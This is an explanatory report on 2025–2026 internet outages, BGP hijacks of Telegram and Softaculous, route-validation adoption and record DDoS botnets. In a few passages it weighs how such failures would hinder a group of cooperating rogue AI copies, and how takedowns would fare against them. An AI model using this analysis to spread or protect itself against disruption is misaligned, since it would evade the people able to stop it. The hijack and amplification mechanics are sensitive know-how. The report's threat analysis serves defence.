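A chatbot or an API can stop answering even when the network and the front end work, because the service must identify the customer before passing a request to a model. On 21 July 2026, a provider's maintenance twice interrupted the database behind OpenAI's logins, for 22 minutes and then for 10. New logins failed, but people already signed in could continue, and OpenAI found no direct effect on the models.

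Microsoft had a longer failure of this type on 29 September 2026, when requests to the OpenAI models it hosts in Sweden failed intermittently for about six hours. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, each request requires a lookup of the customer's account details. An update at a busy time of day cleared the stored copies of those details, and traffic to the lookup service rose to about 20 times normal. The service ran out of network connections. Its health check required a connection to the database, so machines failed the check and restarted repeatedly, which left fewer to handle requests. The fault Microsoft describes was in the lookup service, not in the models.

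### Unreachable models and unfinished work

Losing a domain name or a shared front end cuts off users and any software that depends on the service, but does not by itself stop computation. OpenAI's statement that its backend stayed healthy in November is direct evidence of this for a running AI service. AWS's statement about existing virtual machines is broader but less specific to AI.

Neither company's report mentions training. AWS's summary also doesn't mention the specialised chips that AI models run on, or Bedrock, its service for renting access to models. A training job already running in Virginia could presumably have continued until it had to renew a credential, save its progress to a service it couldn't reach or replace a broken machine. Redshift's trouble suggests that these dependencies can stop work hours after the original fault. It is unknown how often this happened to AI workloads.

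The October outage would have done more to stop a group of cooperating AI copies from growing than to interrupt work in progress. Copies already running on healthy machines could probably have kept exchanging messages if they didn't rely on DynamoDB. Starting more copies in the affected region would have been difficult for nearly eleven hours, though other regions could still have supplied machines. The July 2026 failure would have been worse for copies that needed to coordinate across regions, because it broke the connections between regions.

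As with Facebook's outage, an outsider would probably have had to break in to cause any of these failures on purpose, because each started in a provider's own automation or maintenance. The same is true of an accident on 20 February 2026, when Cloudflare withdrew the BGP routes of some customers who use their own IP addresses. Tuber and Trumic, in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, attribute the withdrawal to a change in how the company manages those addresses. A BGP hijack can also make addresses unreachable, but it requires no access to the systems of the victim or its provider.

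## Two BGP hijacks of 2026: Telegram and Softaculous

A BGP hijack starts in somebody else's network, so it can cut off a company whose own engineers have made no mistake. In June 2026 an Indian carrier announced addresses belonging to the messaging app Telegram to block it in India. The false routes leaked abroad and disrupted Telegram for some users there. In August an attacker announced addresses used by the software vendor Softaculous, then installed malicious software on its customers' servers. Both hijacks drew traffic to the wrong network, but the August attacker needed several more steps to gain access to the servers.

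### Pakistan's hijack of YouTube in 2008

The Telegram hijack had a famous precedent. On 24 February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube by announcing 208.65.153.0/24, a prefix that contained all three of the website's addresses. YouTube announced those addresses as part of a larger block, a /22, so routers preferred the false route because it was more specific. PCCW Global, a carrier that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the internet, passed the route on. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by the European registry for IP addresses, shows the route appearing at 18:47 UTC and reaching its full spread within two minutes.

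YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same /24. Some routers still chose Pakistan Telecom's equally specific route because its path was shorter. Eleven minutes later YouTube announced the two halves of the block as /25s. Routers everywhere should have preferred these more specific routes, but they barely spread. Only 21 of the networks that share their routes with RIPE NCC had the /25 covering YouTube's addresses, compared with 105 for the /24.

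The /25s failed to spread because most operators ignore IPv4 prefixes smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables from growing too large. The effect is visible in a count that APNIC posted to RIPE NCC's *routing-wg* mailing list in October 2026, which included 689,958 /24s and only 702 /25s. A victim can therefore win back traffic from a hijacker who announces a large block by announcing smaller blocks within it, but if the hijacker announces a /24, the victim can usually only announce the same /24 and compete for the traffic.

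PCCW ended the hijack at 21:01 by withdrawing every route that Pakistan Telecom had originated. It had lasted 2 hours and 14 minutes.

### India's block on Telegram

On 16 June 2026 India's government ordered a week-long block on Telegram, where fraudsters were offering to sell the questions for a national medical entrance exam. Indian providers enforced the order in several ways. Xynou and Filastò (2026) found in *India blocked Telegram during exams* that some gave false DNS answers, while others let a user's device connect and then broke the connection as encryption was starting.

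Rcom, formerly Reliance Communications, used BGP to announce Telegram's prefixes as its own, so that traffic for Telegram would come to its routers, which discarded it. The announcements would have affected only Indian users if they had stayed inside India. The timeline below combines Madory (2026), *When Local Blocks Go Global*, and Bhatia (2026), *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*.

| Time on 16 June (UTC) | Event |
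|---|---|
| 07:17 | Rcom begins announcing several Telegram prefixes (Madory) |
| Later that day | Telegram announces smaller blocks inside those prefixes, and its traffic recovers (Madory) |
| 16:14 | Rcom announces the smaller blocks too, and traffic goes astray again (Madory) |
| 18:28 | Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, publicly accuses "Reliance" of hijacking (Bhatia) |
| 20:17 | Some of the false routes are fading from the global table, and others are still visible (Bhatia) |

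Few networks outside India accepted the first announcements. Rcom's route to 91.108.4.0/22, for example, reached only 1.6% of the points from which Kentik monitors BGP. Madory credits Telegram's signed records, which named Telegram as the only rightful origin and so made Rcom's routes invalid. The size of the prefix probably helped too. Telegram was already announcing the same /22, so even a network that didn't check the records would have taken Rcom's route only if it preferred that route to Telegram's.

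The 1.6% is a share of monitoring points, not users. It covers one prefix and excludes the smaller blocks that Rcom hijacked in the afternoon. Madory's traffic data show that a small portion of Telegram's worldwide traffic went to India and disappeared there, until Telegram's smaller blocks brought it back for a few hours.

Two hijacks of Twitter are better evidence that signed records help. During the military coup in Myanmar in February 2021, a provider leaked false routes for Twitter through an internet exchange and disrupted the service across the region. Twitter then signed all its routes. When a Russian provider made the same mistake a year later, the damage was much smaller. Leaks from Iraq's block on Telegram in 2023 and Brazil's later block on X, formerly Twitter, also did little harm, although Madory can't be sure that validation was the reason in the Iraqi case.

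In June, the carriers closest to Rcom did not reject invalid routes. Bhatia names FLAG and Tata Communications, and Madory adds Airtel. Madory argues that the incident would have stayed inside India if all three had rejected them.

### Did Rcom mean to do it?

Durov treated the hijack as deliberate. In The South First's *Telegram founder accuses Reliance of resorting to BGP hijacking*, technology policy researcher Pranesh Prakash blamed incompetence at Rcom and said there was "zero evidence" of intent. Bhatia also suspects a mistake. He thinks an engineer added Telegram's prefixes to the list a carrier keeps of its own large address blocks to announce to the world.

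Bhatia's best argument is that Rcom named itself as the origin of the routes, which made them easy to reject. An attacker who wanted to cut off Telegram worldwide would have put Telegram's own AS number at the end of the path, and the routes would have passed origin validation.

Madory calls the incident both intentional and accidental, which seems right. Rcom meant to capture Telegram's traffic, since it targeted the smaller address blocks a few hours after Telegram began its countermeasure. But an engineer who was only trying to keep Telegram blocked within the country would have done the same, so the afternoon hijack is weak evidence of whether Rcom wanted to affect other countries.

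Four days later, Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config*, found Indian providers other than Rcom, including Tata Teleservices and Lightstorm, announcing Telegram prefixes. Most of the prefixes were IPv6, and the announcements he examined had reached only smaller networks, mostly in India.

### The false route to Softaculous

Softaculous makes Virtualizor, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage virtual machines. One master installation can control hundreds of servers, according to a news item circulated by the Australian security organisation AusCERT (2026). Virtualizor's update servers and Softaculous's billing site use addresses that belong to the German hosting company Hetzner.

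At 20:57 UTC on 28 August 2026, a new route appeared for 162.55.80.0/24, the block that contained those addresses. It came from NexonHost, another hosting company, through the carrier Zet.net. In *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, Madory (2026) suspects that someone had either broken into NexonHost or become its customer and exploited gaps in its security.

The attacker ended the announced path with Hetzner's AS number, as Bhatia had said a deliberate hijacker would. This made it look as though Hetzner had originated the route and NexonHost was only passing it on.

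The prefix also had to be a size that Hetzner's signed record allowed. The record let Hetzner announce 162.55.0.0/16 or any block inside it down to a /24. That covered one /16, two /17s, four /18s and so on up to 256 /24s, or 511 prefixes in total, so the attacker's /24 was valid. It also had no competing /24, because Hetzner normally announced only the /16 for Softaculous's addresses.

Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) measures the hijack's spread across 368 networks that share their routes with RIPE NCC. While the hijack was active, typically about 266 of them (72%) were sending traffic for the block towards the attacker. All 368 carried the false route at some point.

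The route was unstable, with about 10,600 withdrawals in 33 hours. Some networks temporarily ignore a route that keeps appearing and disappearing, and this suppressed it further. Virtualizor's snapshots were taken every ten minutes. Just over a third of the snapshots from the first night show heavy diversion, compared with about nine-tenths from the second. The method can undercount when a route changes this quickly, so the first night's figure may be too low. Over the whole period, an average of 28% of the networks were diverted at any one time.

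### From misdirected traffic to control of servers

Once the route was in place, the attacker could have discarded the traffic, as Rcom did, and caused an outage at Softaculous. To get into customers' servers, the attacker also had to defeat three other protections or find them missing.

The connections were encrypted, so a server had to prove its identity to a browser or update program with a TLS certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a key belongs to a domain name. Authorities such as Let's Encrypt issue certificates automatically to applicants who show that they control the domain. The authority usually tests this by contacting the server at the domain's address. During the hijack, the test for Softaculous's domains reached the attacker's server, which passed, and the attacker obtained a certificate covering 26 names.

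To defend against this, Let's Encrypt runs the test from several places around the world and issues a certificate only if enough of them agree. A hijack that affects one region will fool only some of the test points. But Madory explains that the false /24 had spread so widely that the attacker controlled the answers at enough points to get the certificate.

A signature on the update itself would have been the last protection. A vendor can sign each package with a key that it keeps off its public servers, and the customer's software then rejects any package without a genuine signature, whichever server sent it. Virtualizor's software did not yet check signatures, so an installation that looked for updates while its traffic was hijacked connected to the attacker's server, received a valid certificate and accepted a malicious package.

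The package installed a background service with a name like a Java updater's. Teramont (2026), a hosting company, reports that affected providers also found an unauthorised account, a new login key with full administrator rights and signs that the attacker had worked interactively on a machine. By then, the attacker had broken into those systems.

Virtualizor believes that only a handful of servers received the package, even though the hijack at times captured most of the internet's routes to the update server. An installation was affected only if it checked for updates while its traffic was being diverted and finished the download. The company can't identify every affected server because the connections went to the attacker and don't appear in its own logs. It also warned customers who had logged in to the billing site during those 33 hours to change their passwords.

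Attackers had combined hijacks with certificates before. In 2022 the method was used against KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, to deliver a malicious script to users over an encrypted connection. That August, someone hijacked Amazon addresses used by Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, for about two and a half hours. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) puts the theft at roughly $235,000. Like the Softaculous hijack four years later, this one involved a forged origin and a permissive record.

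### What a strict record would have changed

A strict record authorises only the prefixes that the holder announces. If Hetzner's record had authorised only the /16, the attacker's /24 would have been invalid even with a forged origin.

The attacker could still have announced the whole /16 with Hetzner's number at the end of the path. That route would have been valid, but it would have competed with Hetzner's own. Routers usually prefer shorter paths, and a forged path contains at least one extra network because it must include the hijacker's number as well as the victim's. Networks close to NexonHost might have followed the forged route, but most of the internet would probably still have reached Hetzner.

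Madory thinks strict records would have shrunk the hijack enough for Let's Encrypt's test points to get different results, and the attacker would not have received a certificate. This is plausible, because Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. It isn't guaranteed, because whether the attacker gets a certificate depends on where the test points are, not on the average network.

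Internet standards already advise network operators to avoid permissive records except in special circumstances. At the time of the Celer theft, Amazon's record allowed anything from a /10 to a /24, but Amazon now matches its records to its routes. Strict records take more work, because someone must update them whenever the routing changes. They can also slow down a victim's response. Hetzner eventually fought the hijack by announcing the /24 itself, which its permissive record allowed. With a strict record, it would have had to publish a new record first, or networks that reject invalid routes would have rejected its announcement too. A strict record still seems the better choice, because it would have made the hijack much smaller to begin with.

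### Checking the path as well as the origin

Origin validation works well against mistakes such as the leak at Cox. But after studying that leak, APNIC Labs concluded that origin filters "will not foil a determined attacker".

Some failures involve no false origin or path. On 20 May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent a BGP message with a corrupted optional field. Some makes of router discarded the field, while others passed it intact to Arista routers, which closed their connections to the neighbours that sent it. APNIC describes more than 150,000 routing updates within ten seconds and unstable connections at companies including Starlink and Disney. RPKI does not check for this kind of error, and Arista fixed the problem with a software update.

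To guard against false paths, engineers designed BGPsec, a protocol in which each network along the path adds its signature. Almost nobody uses it, because a single network that hasn't adopted it removes the protection for everyone further along. A less demanding scheme, ASPA, has each network publish a signed list of its providers.

The draft standard *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape a legitimate path should have. The path first climbs from customers to their providers, may then cross once between two networks that exchange traffic as equals, and then descends from providers to customers. A router compares each step with the published lists and treats the path as invalid if the steps can't fit this shape, or as "unknown" if too few lists exist to decide.

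The false route to Softaculous shows why it matters which network checks a route. The path ran from Hetzner to NexonHost to Zet.net. Zet.net received the route from a customer, so every step up to that point should have gone from a customer to its provider. If Hetzner had published a list of its providers that didn't include NexonHost, Zet.net could have seen that the step from Hetzner to NexonHost broke this rule, declared the route invalid and stopped it at the first carrier.

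Now suppose that Zet.net didn't check the route and passed it to one of its own customers. As far as that customer could tell, the route might have passed legitimately from Hetzner to NexonHost as equals, then from NexonHost down to Zet.net as its customer. The customer could rule this out only if Zet.net had published a list of its providers and NexonHost wasn't on it. Otherwise the result is unknown, and the draft recommends treating unknown routes the same as valid ones.

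An attacker can also try to make a forged path more convincing by inserting one of the victim's real providers next to the victim. APNIC (2026) notes that this works only if the inserted provider has published no list of its own, and that it makes the path longer and so less attractive. But the extra length matters only when the false route competes with a real one of the same size. An uncontested /24 wins no matter how long its path is. ASPA therefore protects best when combined with strict records, which prevent the attacker from announcing a smaller block.

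ASPA may also miss a hijack by the victim's own provider. Azimov and colleagues consider such a hijack unrealistic, since the two companies normally have a contract and the customer can leave. ASPA would have added little in the Telegram case, because Rcom's routes were already invalid and the nearest carriers accepted them anyway.

### How many networks sign and check

Most routes now have signed origins. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 705,032 signed and valid prefixes out of 1,058,575 on 20 June, or 66.6%, up from the 60.3% APNIC reported for February. Ipregistry, citing the network operator Hurricane Electric, gives 67.16% for IPv4 and IPv6 together on 26 July.

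The October edition of the same routing table report gives only 55% for IPv4, with about 110,000 fewer signed prefixes than in June, and does not explain the drop. A measurement error seems more likely than the disappearance of so many records, but the summer figures are safer to use until someone explains the difference.

Rejecting invalid routes lags behind. APNIC cites a study of more than 28,000 networks, which found that 36.2% did no origin validation and only 12.3% had full protection, which leaves about half with partial protection. Sparkle, one of the largest carriers, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026).

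| Practice | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signing the origin of routes | 66.6% of IPv4 prefixes in June (APNIC), 67.16% of all prefixes in July (Ipregistry) |
| Rejecting routes with an invalid origin | 12.3% of networks fully protected, 36.2% with no validation (APNIC) |
| Publishing a list of providers (ASPA) | 2.54% of networks in July (Ipregistry) |
| Checking paths against those lists | Low, with no reliable count |

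ASPA adoption has grown since early in the year, when Snijders found it at roughly 0.5% of networks. By 26 July, 2,229 of 87,892 networks (about 2.5%) had published a list. Three of the five regional registries let their members publish lists, and APNIC expects the other two to follow by the end of 2026. The rules for checking paths are still a draft, and LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, warns that the details may change.

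Very few routers can do the checking. *ASPA* (Bruijnzeels, 2026), a June presentation from RIPE NCC, lists three free software packages that support it and one Cisco system in testing. The slide on how many networks check paths contains only a question mark. Bruijnzeels also compared about 700,000 distinct paths with the published lists, which did not cover 93.7% of them at all, confirmed 0.2% as valid and showed 0.5% to be invalid.

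Some of those invalid paths may be harmless. When RIPE NCC tried path validation on the network at one of its meetings, it found that two networks had left a company off their provider lists because they considered it a peer, although it was carrying their IPv6 traffic as a provider. Given those lists, the check correctly treated the path as invalid. If many networks rejected such paths, mistakes in the lists would cause outages.

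### A hijack obtained with forged business documents

In July 2025 someone got permission to announce routes by posing as a small Indonesian internet provider. According to APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), the impostor used forged documents and a domain name similar to the real one. A multinational carrier connected the impostor under the provider's AS number without checking the company's identity or its ownership of the domain.

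The impostor then announced addresses belonging to LACNIC three times over four days, for about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. It forged the origins in these announcements and placed the Indonesian AS number in the path as if that network were the origins' provider. Permissive records made the smaller prefixes valid, as they did for the Softaculous attacker.

The first sign was a complaint from a user whose emails left the server but never arrived. It was late in the evening, and the staff assumed it was a routine fault and planned to look the next day. When they investigated, suspicion fell on the Indonesian provider, which knew nothing about it and later received an apology. The registries for Latin America, the Asia-Pacific region and Indonesia together established the fraud, and the carrier closed the connection.

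APNIC interprets the short bursts as reconnaissance to test how far suspicious routes would spread. The evidence on this is unclear, because APNIC's account says both that the announcements reached a small part of the internet and that they spread widely. APNIC suggests simple precautions for carriers, such as phoning the contact listed in the registry and refusing letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge. ASPA would have made this hijack much harder, but carriers can't use signed records to verify that someone applying for a connection is who they claim to be.

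### Who can announce a route, and who can remove it

In principle, any of the tens of thousands of networks that use BGP can announce a false route without exploiting a flaw in the victim's computers. An attacker who doesn't have a network must first get access to one. The impostor of 2025 did this with paperwork, and the Softaculous attacker either broke into NexonHost or bought its services. So a hijacker who doesn't break into the victim's systems may still break into another company's, probably a smaller and less careful one.

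The carrier nearest the hijacker has the best chance to stop a hijack. PCCW, FLAG and Zet.net each passed on a false route that they could have refused. Once a carrier passes on a false route, how far it spreads depends on whether it is valid and whether it is more specific than the real one.

| Hijack | Reach | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2008 | Full extent within two minutes | 2 h 14 min | The carrier withdrew the routes |
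| Telegram, 2026 | 1.6% of Kentik's monitoring points, for one prefix | At least 13 h, with a recovery in between | Rcom stopped, or its carriers began filtering |
| Softaculous, 2026 | About 72% of monitored networks while active | Two waves of roughly 12 h and 10 h | Hetzner announced the same /24 |

If an AI's sites communicated over the public internet, a successful hijack of one site's addresses could isolate it from most of the others for hours. A route as unstable as the one to Softaculous might be worse than a continuous outage, because a training run would have to keep dropping and readmitting the site. The sites could avoid an intrusion fairly easily by exchanging keys in advance and accepting only signed software, but encryption can't recover the diverted packets.

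Victims recover by announcing their own routes or by persuading someone else to act. Softaculous had to persuade Hetzner, because its addresses belonged to Hetzner. Virtualizor complained that Hetzner gave no warning and took about 12 hours to announce the /24, after repeated requests. Ten minutes after the announcement appeared, none of the monitored networks were still sending traffic to the attacker.

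Hetzner then withdrew its /24 in the early afternoon, and the hijack returned less than six hours later. It lasted through a second night, until Hetzner announced the block again and this time left the route in place. Automatic monitoring might have shortened the attack considerably. The forged origin made the new /24 look like Hetzner's own, but Madory notes that nearly every observer saw it arriving through one little-known hosting company, which should have looked odd.

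Once the false routes were gone, Telegram's users outside India could reconnect without doing anything, but Virtualizor's customers had to search every server for the attacker's service, replace their access keys and look for accounts they didn't recognise.

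## The Aisuru and Kimwolf denial-of-service attacks

A DDoS attack can be launched from rented, infected home devices, whereas a BGP hijacker needs access to a network that can announce routes. The largest DDoS attack on record reached 31.4 terabits (trillions of bits) per second in early November 2025, about two weeks before the outage that Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected the Aisuru botnet had caused. According to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, the attack lasted 35 seconds and the company's software blocked it automatically. Paganini (2026), in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*, attributes the attack to Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf.

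### Floods of traffic, floods of requests and amplification

A flood of traffic fills the link between the target and the rest of the internet. Suppose a company has a link of 1 gigabit per second, and its customers normally use 300 megabits of it. If an attacker sends another 2 gigabits per second, the total is 2.3 times what the link can carry. The router in front of the link drops the excess without distinguishing customers' packets from the attacker's, so the customers lose about 57% of theirs. The real loss is usually worse, because ordinary programs send more slowly when their packets go missing, while the attacker's machines keep sending at the same rate.

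The company can't solve this with a filter at its own end, because the attack traffic fills the link before it reaches the filter. The company's internet provider or a DDoS protection service has to discard that traffic further upstream.

If each infected device uploads 10 megabits per second, 70 of them use up the company's spare 700 megabits per second, and 10,000 fill a 100-gigabit-per-second link, the kind data centres use. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, estimates that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website and that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline.

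Network equipment can also fail before the link is full, because a router has to examine every packet, however small. A 1-gigabit link carries about 80,000 full-sized packets a second, or well over a million tiny ones.

A flood of requests exhausts the servers instead. For example, a website that uses 50 milliseconds of processor time per search and has 16 processors can answer 320 searches a second. A thousand devices each sending one search a second would give it about three times as much work as it can do. At roughly a kilobyte per request, they would use only 8 megabits per second of the link, and the traffic might look like that of an unusually busy day. A chatbot uses far more computing for each reply. Logins and usage limits keep most strangers away from the model, but the login page has to accept requests from anyone.

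Attackers can aim the same kind of flood at a company's authoritative DNS servers, so that its names stop resolving. These floods grew from 25.7% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked in the first quarter of 2026 to 40% in the second. (Network-layer attacks are those aimed at links and network equipment. Cloudflare counts floods of web requests separately.)

Reflection with amplification lets a small botnet produce as much attack traffic as a large one. The attacker sends queries to third-party servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the replies go to the victim. If a 60-byte query produces a 3,000-byte reply, the traffic grows by a factor of 3,000 / 60 = 50, and 2 gigabits per second of queries become 100 gigabits per second of replies. This works only with protocols that let a server reply without first verifying the sender's address.

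A defence against amplification through one protocol is of limited use because attackers change protocols quickly. Attacks that used CLDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in office directories, grew almost sevenfold between the first and second quarters of 2026. In the third quarter they fell by 99.5%, while amplification through DNS servers roughly tripled (Cloudflare, 2026).

### The record attack of November 2025

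The record size of a denial-of-service attack rose more than fivefold in about a year. *Record-breaking 5.6 Tbps DDoS attack and global DDoS trends for 2024 Q4* (Yoachimik and Pacheco) describes the first attack in the table below, *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) the second, and *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) the third.

| Peak | Date | Number of 100-gigabit links it would fill |
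|---|---|---|
| 5.6 terabits per second | Late 2024 | 56 |
| 7.3 terabits per second | Mid-May 2025 | 73 |
| 29.7 terabits per second | Around the start of October 2025 | 297 |
| 31.4 terabits per second | Early November 2025 | 314 |

Cloudflare's review of the year, published on 15 December, places the last attack, which set the record, in early November. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* wrongly gives 19 December. According to Cloudflare's fourth-quarter report, a separate campaign began that day, some weeks after the record, and peaked at 24 terabits per second. TechRadar seems to have merged the two events.

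If the attack had run at its peak for all 35 seconds, it would have delivered 31.4 × 35 / 8 ≈ 137 terabytes. Cloudflare estimates that the combined botnet had between 1 and 4 million devices. If all of them had taken part, each would have sent between 8 and 31 megabits per second, which many home connections can support.

Cloudflare gives its total network capacity as 500 terabits per second, so the record attack would use about 6% of it. Spread evenly over the company's 330 or so cities, the attack would come to roughly 95 gigabits per second in each, less than one 100-gigabit link. These are best-case figures, because the capacity dates from 2026 and may have been lower in November 2025, and the network also carries customers' ordinary traffic. Attacks are not evenly spread either. In the second quarter of 2026, 21.4% of the attack requests that Cloudflare blocked came from Brazil.

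The December campaign, which Cloudflare named "The Night Before Christmas", was smaller at its peak but lasted much longer. Over about 17 days, the company blocked 902 very large attacks, averaging 4 terabits per second. The biggest flood of requests reached 205 million a second, which Cloudflare compares to everyone in Britain, Germany and Spain loading a website in the same second.

Neither of Cloudflare's 2026 reports, which run to the end of September, announces a larger attack than the one in November.

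### Defences that act before anyone sees the alert

An attack that lasts 35 seconds is over before an engineer can open the alert, so software has to detect and discard the traffic on its own. Cloudflare runs this software in every city where it has equipment. Early in 2025 its network withstood an 18-day campaign that included 6.6 million attacks on Cloudflare itself, and its staff discovered the campaign only while preparing a quarterly report.

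A brief flood can do lasting damage to a target without such protection. Routes may become unstable, and programs may time out and retry long after the traffic has stopped. Cloudflare warns that full recovery can take hours or days. A distributed training run could probably wait out 35 seconds without communication between its sites, but it might lose more time while its software reconnected them.

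Automatic defences can also block honest traffic, as one did during OpenAI's recovery from the July 2026 network failure.

Very large attacks are a tiny share of the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks, of which 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare associates this pattern with "booter" services, which sell short attacks to anyone. An attack close to 1 gigabit per second would still take the imaginary company above offline.

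AI companies are among the targets. Yoachimik and Pacheco found that floods of web requests against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% from August to September 2025. They connect the rise with public worry about AI, but their only evidence is that both happened in the same month. Generative AI services were also among the most frequent targets of the largest attacks in the following quarter.

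Cloudflare sells protection against DDoS attacks, so it has an interest in making them look frightening and its defences look good. Its figures also cover only its own network, where it blocks nearly every attack, so they can't show how often attacks succeed against companies with weaker protection or none.

The attack counts are particularly uncertain. The 18-day campaign contributed about 13.5 million of the 34.4 million network-layer attacks that Cloudflare counted in 2025, but a different method might have counted it as one long attack. Gibson (2026), in *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks*, reports that NETSCOUT, another protection company, counted 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, while Cloudflare counted 23.2 million network-layer attacks on its own network in the same period.

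The peak sizes have better support. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) also puts some of the attacks at about 30 terabits per second. But Cloudflare assisted the investigation, so its figure and the department's may not be independent.

### Millions of break-ins behind each flood

Attackers can flood a target's systems without breaking into them, but someone has to break into the huge number of devices in the botnet that sends the traffic. The victims of those break-ins are the owners of web cameras, digital video recorders, routers and television boxes, who may never notice.

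KrebsOnSecurity (2026) traces Aisuru to late 2024. In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could infect devices behind a home router, which blocks most connections that start outside the home network. On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness that Kimwolf was exploiting. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf's spread somewhat, but other botnets soon copied the method and competed for the same devices.

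Estimates of Kimwolf's size and activity vary widely. Researchers at the security lab XLab took over one of its command domains, saw about 2.7 million IP addresses contact it in three days, and concluded that the botnet had more than 1.8 million devices. According to Paganini, XLab also counted 1.7 billion attack commands between 19 and 22 November 2025, while the Justice Department attributes only about 25,000 to Kimwolf in total. The figures might be compatible if XLab counted each command once for every device that received it. Dividing 1.7 billion by 1.8 million gives about 940 separate commands, well within the Justice Department's total.

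The person who orders an attack often hasn't broken into anything. Yoachimik and Pacheco report that distributors rented out parts of Aisuru for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Some victims told the Justice Department that they had lost tens of thousands of dollars, and some attackers demanded payment to stop.

Renting part of Aisuru is a much easier way to disrupt a network than hijacking BGP routes, though the low price matters less if the target has good protection. Yoachimik and Pacheco write that a rented part of the botnet could cripple the networks of whole nations, but they give no example of a customer who did so. They also don't say how much traffic the money buys, and part of the botnet would presumably produce much less than the record attack.

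### The police action and the botnets that followed

On 19 March 2026 American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators the same day. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices. The Justice Department counts over 200,000 attack commands from Aisuru, 90,000 from JackSkid and 1,000 from Mossad.

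Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reports that he also faces a U.S. charge of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. That charge concerns breaking into devices, the part of running a botnet that is easiest to prosecute.

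Cloudflare blocked 935 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first half of 2026, 805 of them in the second quarter. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare suggests the police action may be the reason.

The timing gives this explanation only weak support. Subtracting 805 from 935 leaves 130 attacks in the first quarter, which was nearly over when the seizures took place. That is fewer than in the quietest month of 2025, when Cloudflare recorded just over 150. So the number was low before the police acted, rose sixfold over the next three months and only then fell. Synthient's disclosure in January might help explain the quiet first quarter, and the arrest in May fits the later decline better than the seizures do. Another possible cause of the decline is Operation PowerOFF, in which 21 countries took down 53 domains and targeted more than 75,000 customers of DDoS-for-hire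 services. Cloudflare mentions it as a possible reason for the fall in total attack traffic after April.

Seizing a control server doesn't fix the weaknesses in the infected devices, so another criminal can take them over. Cloudflare names two newer variants, Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. It also found that botnets based on Mirai, malware that first became notorious in 2016, sent 57 petabytes in August, about a fifth of all the network-layer attack traffic that Cloudflare blocked in the quarter. The longest sustained Mirai attack of the quarter lasted 49.7 hours, from 19 to 21 August, about 5,000 times as long as the record flood of November. Cloudflare doesn't give the attack's peak size.

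KrebsOnSecurity (2026) later reported another takedown. The experts involved expected it to cut a botnet off from more than 10 million additional devices, including karaoke machines.

These takedowns are also a form of disruption. A botnet is a program with copies in millions of places, and the police tried to stop it by cutting the copies off from their controllers. This works to the extent that the copies wait for orders and can't find a new source of them. Kimwolf's later versions used domain names that were harder to seize because they were recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can edit. A rogue AI whose copies could plan for themselves would depend less on central orders than a botnet does, so cutting off those orders would probably achieve less.

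### The attack on Dyn in 2016

An attacker can do a lot of damage to well-protected companies by flooding a supplier they share. On 21 October 2016 a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, which ran authoritative DNS servers for many large websites. The Open University's *Learning from major cyber security incidents* lists Twitter, Netflix, Spotify, Reddit, PayPal and eBay among the sites that people couldn't reach for hours. The attack didn't target these companies directly, and their own servers could have kept running.

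Dyn recorded two waves, from about 11:10 to 13:20 UTC and from 15:50 to 17:00, a total of 3 hours and 20 minutes. Help Net Security's *Dyn DDoS attack post-mortem* (2016) gives Dyn's corrected figure of about 100,000 infected devices, after early reports of tens of millions of IP addresses.

Most of the other addresses belonged to legitimate resolvers that were retrying after getting no answer. According to Dark Reading's *DDoS On Dyn Used Malicious TCP, UDP Traffic* (2016), these retries made the attack worse. Together with the malicious queries, they raised traffic to between 10 and 20 times its normal level, and Dyn had trouble telling the retries from the malicious queries. Facebook's outage five years later caused the same kind of retries, though there was no attacker.

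The botnets that police disrupted in March 2026 had about 30 times as many devices as the one that attacked Dyn. The large DNS companies have also added capacity and automatic filtering, so a repeat of that attack wouldn't be 30 times as easy. A website that had used a second DNS company, instead of depending on Dyn alone, could have remained reachable for many users, provided that the attacker didn't flood both.

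### Flooding the links around a target

Large botnets can also harm networks that nobody meant to attack. Paganini describes broadband customers' infected devices sending floods of more than 1.5 terabits per second at outside targets, which disrupted service for the providers' other customers. Some floods of more than 4 billion packets per second made router components fail.

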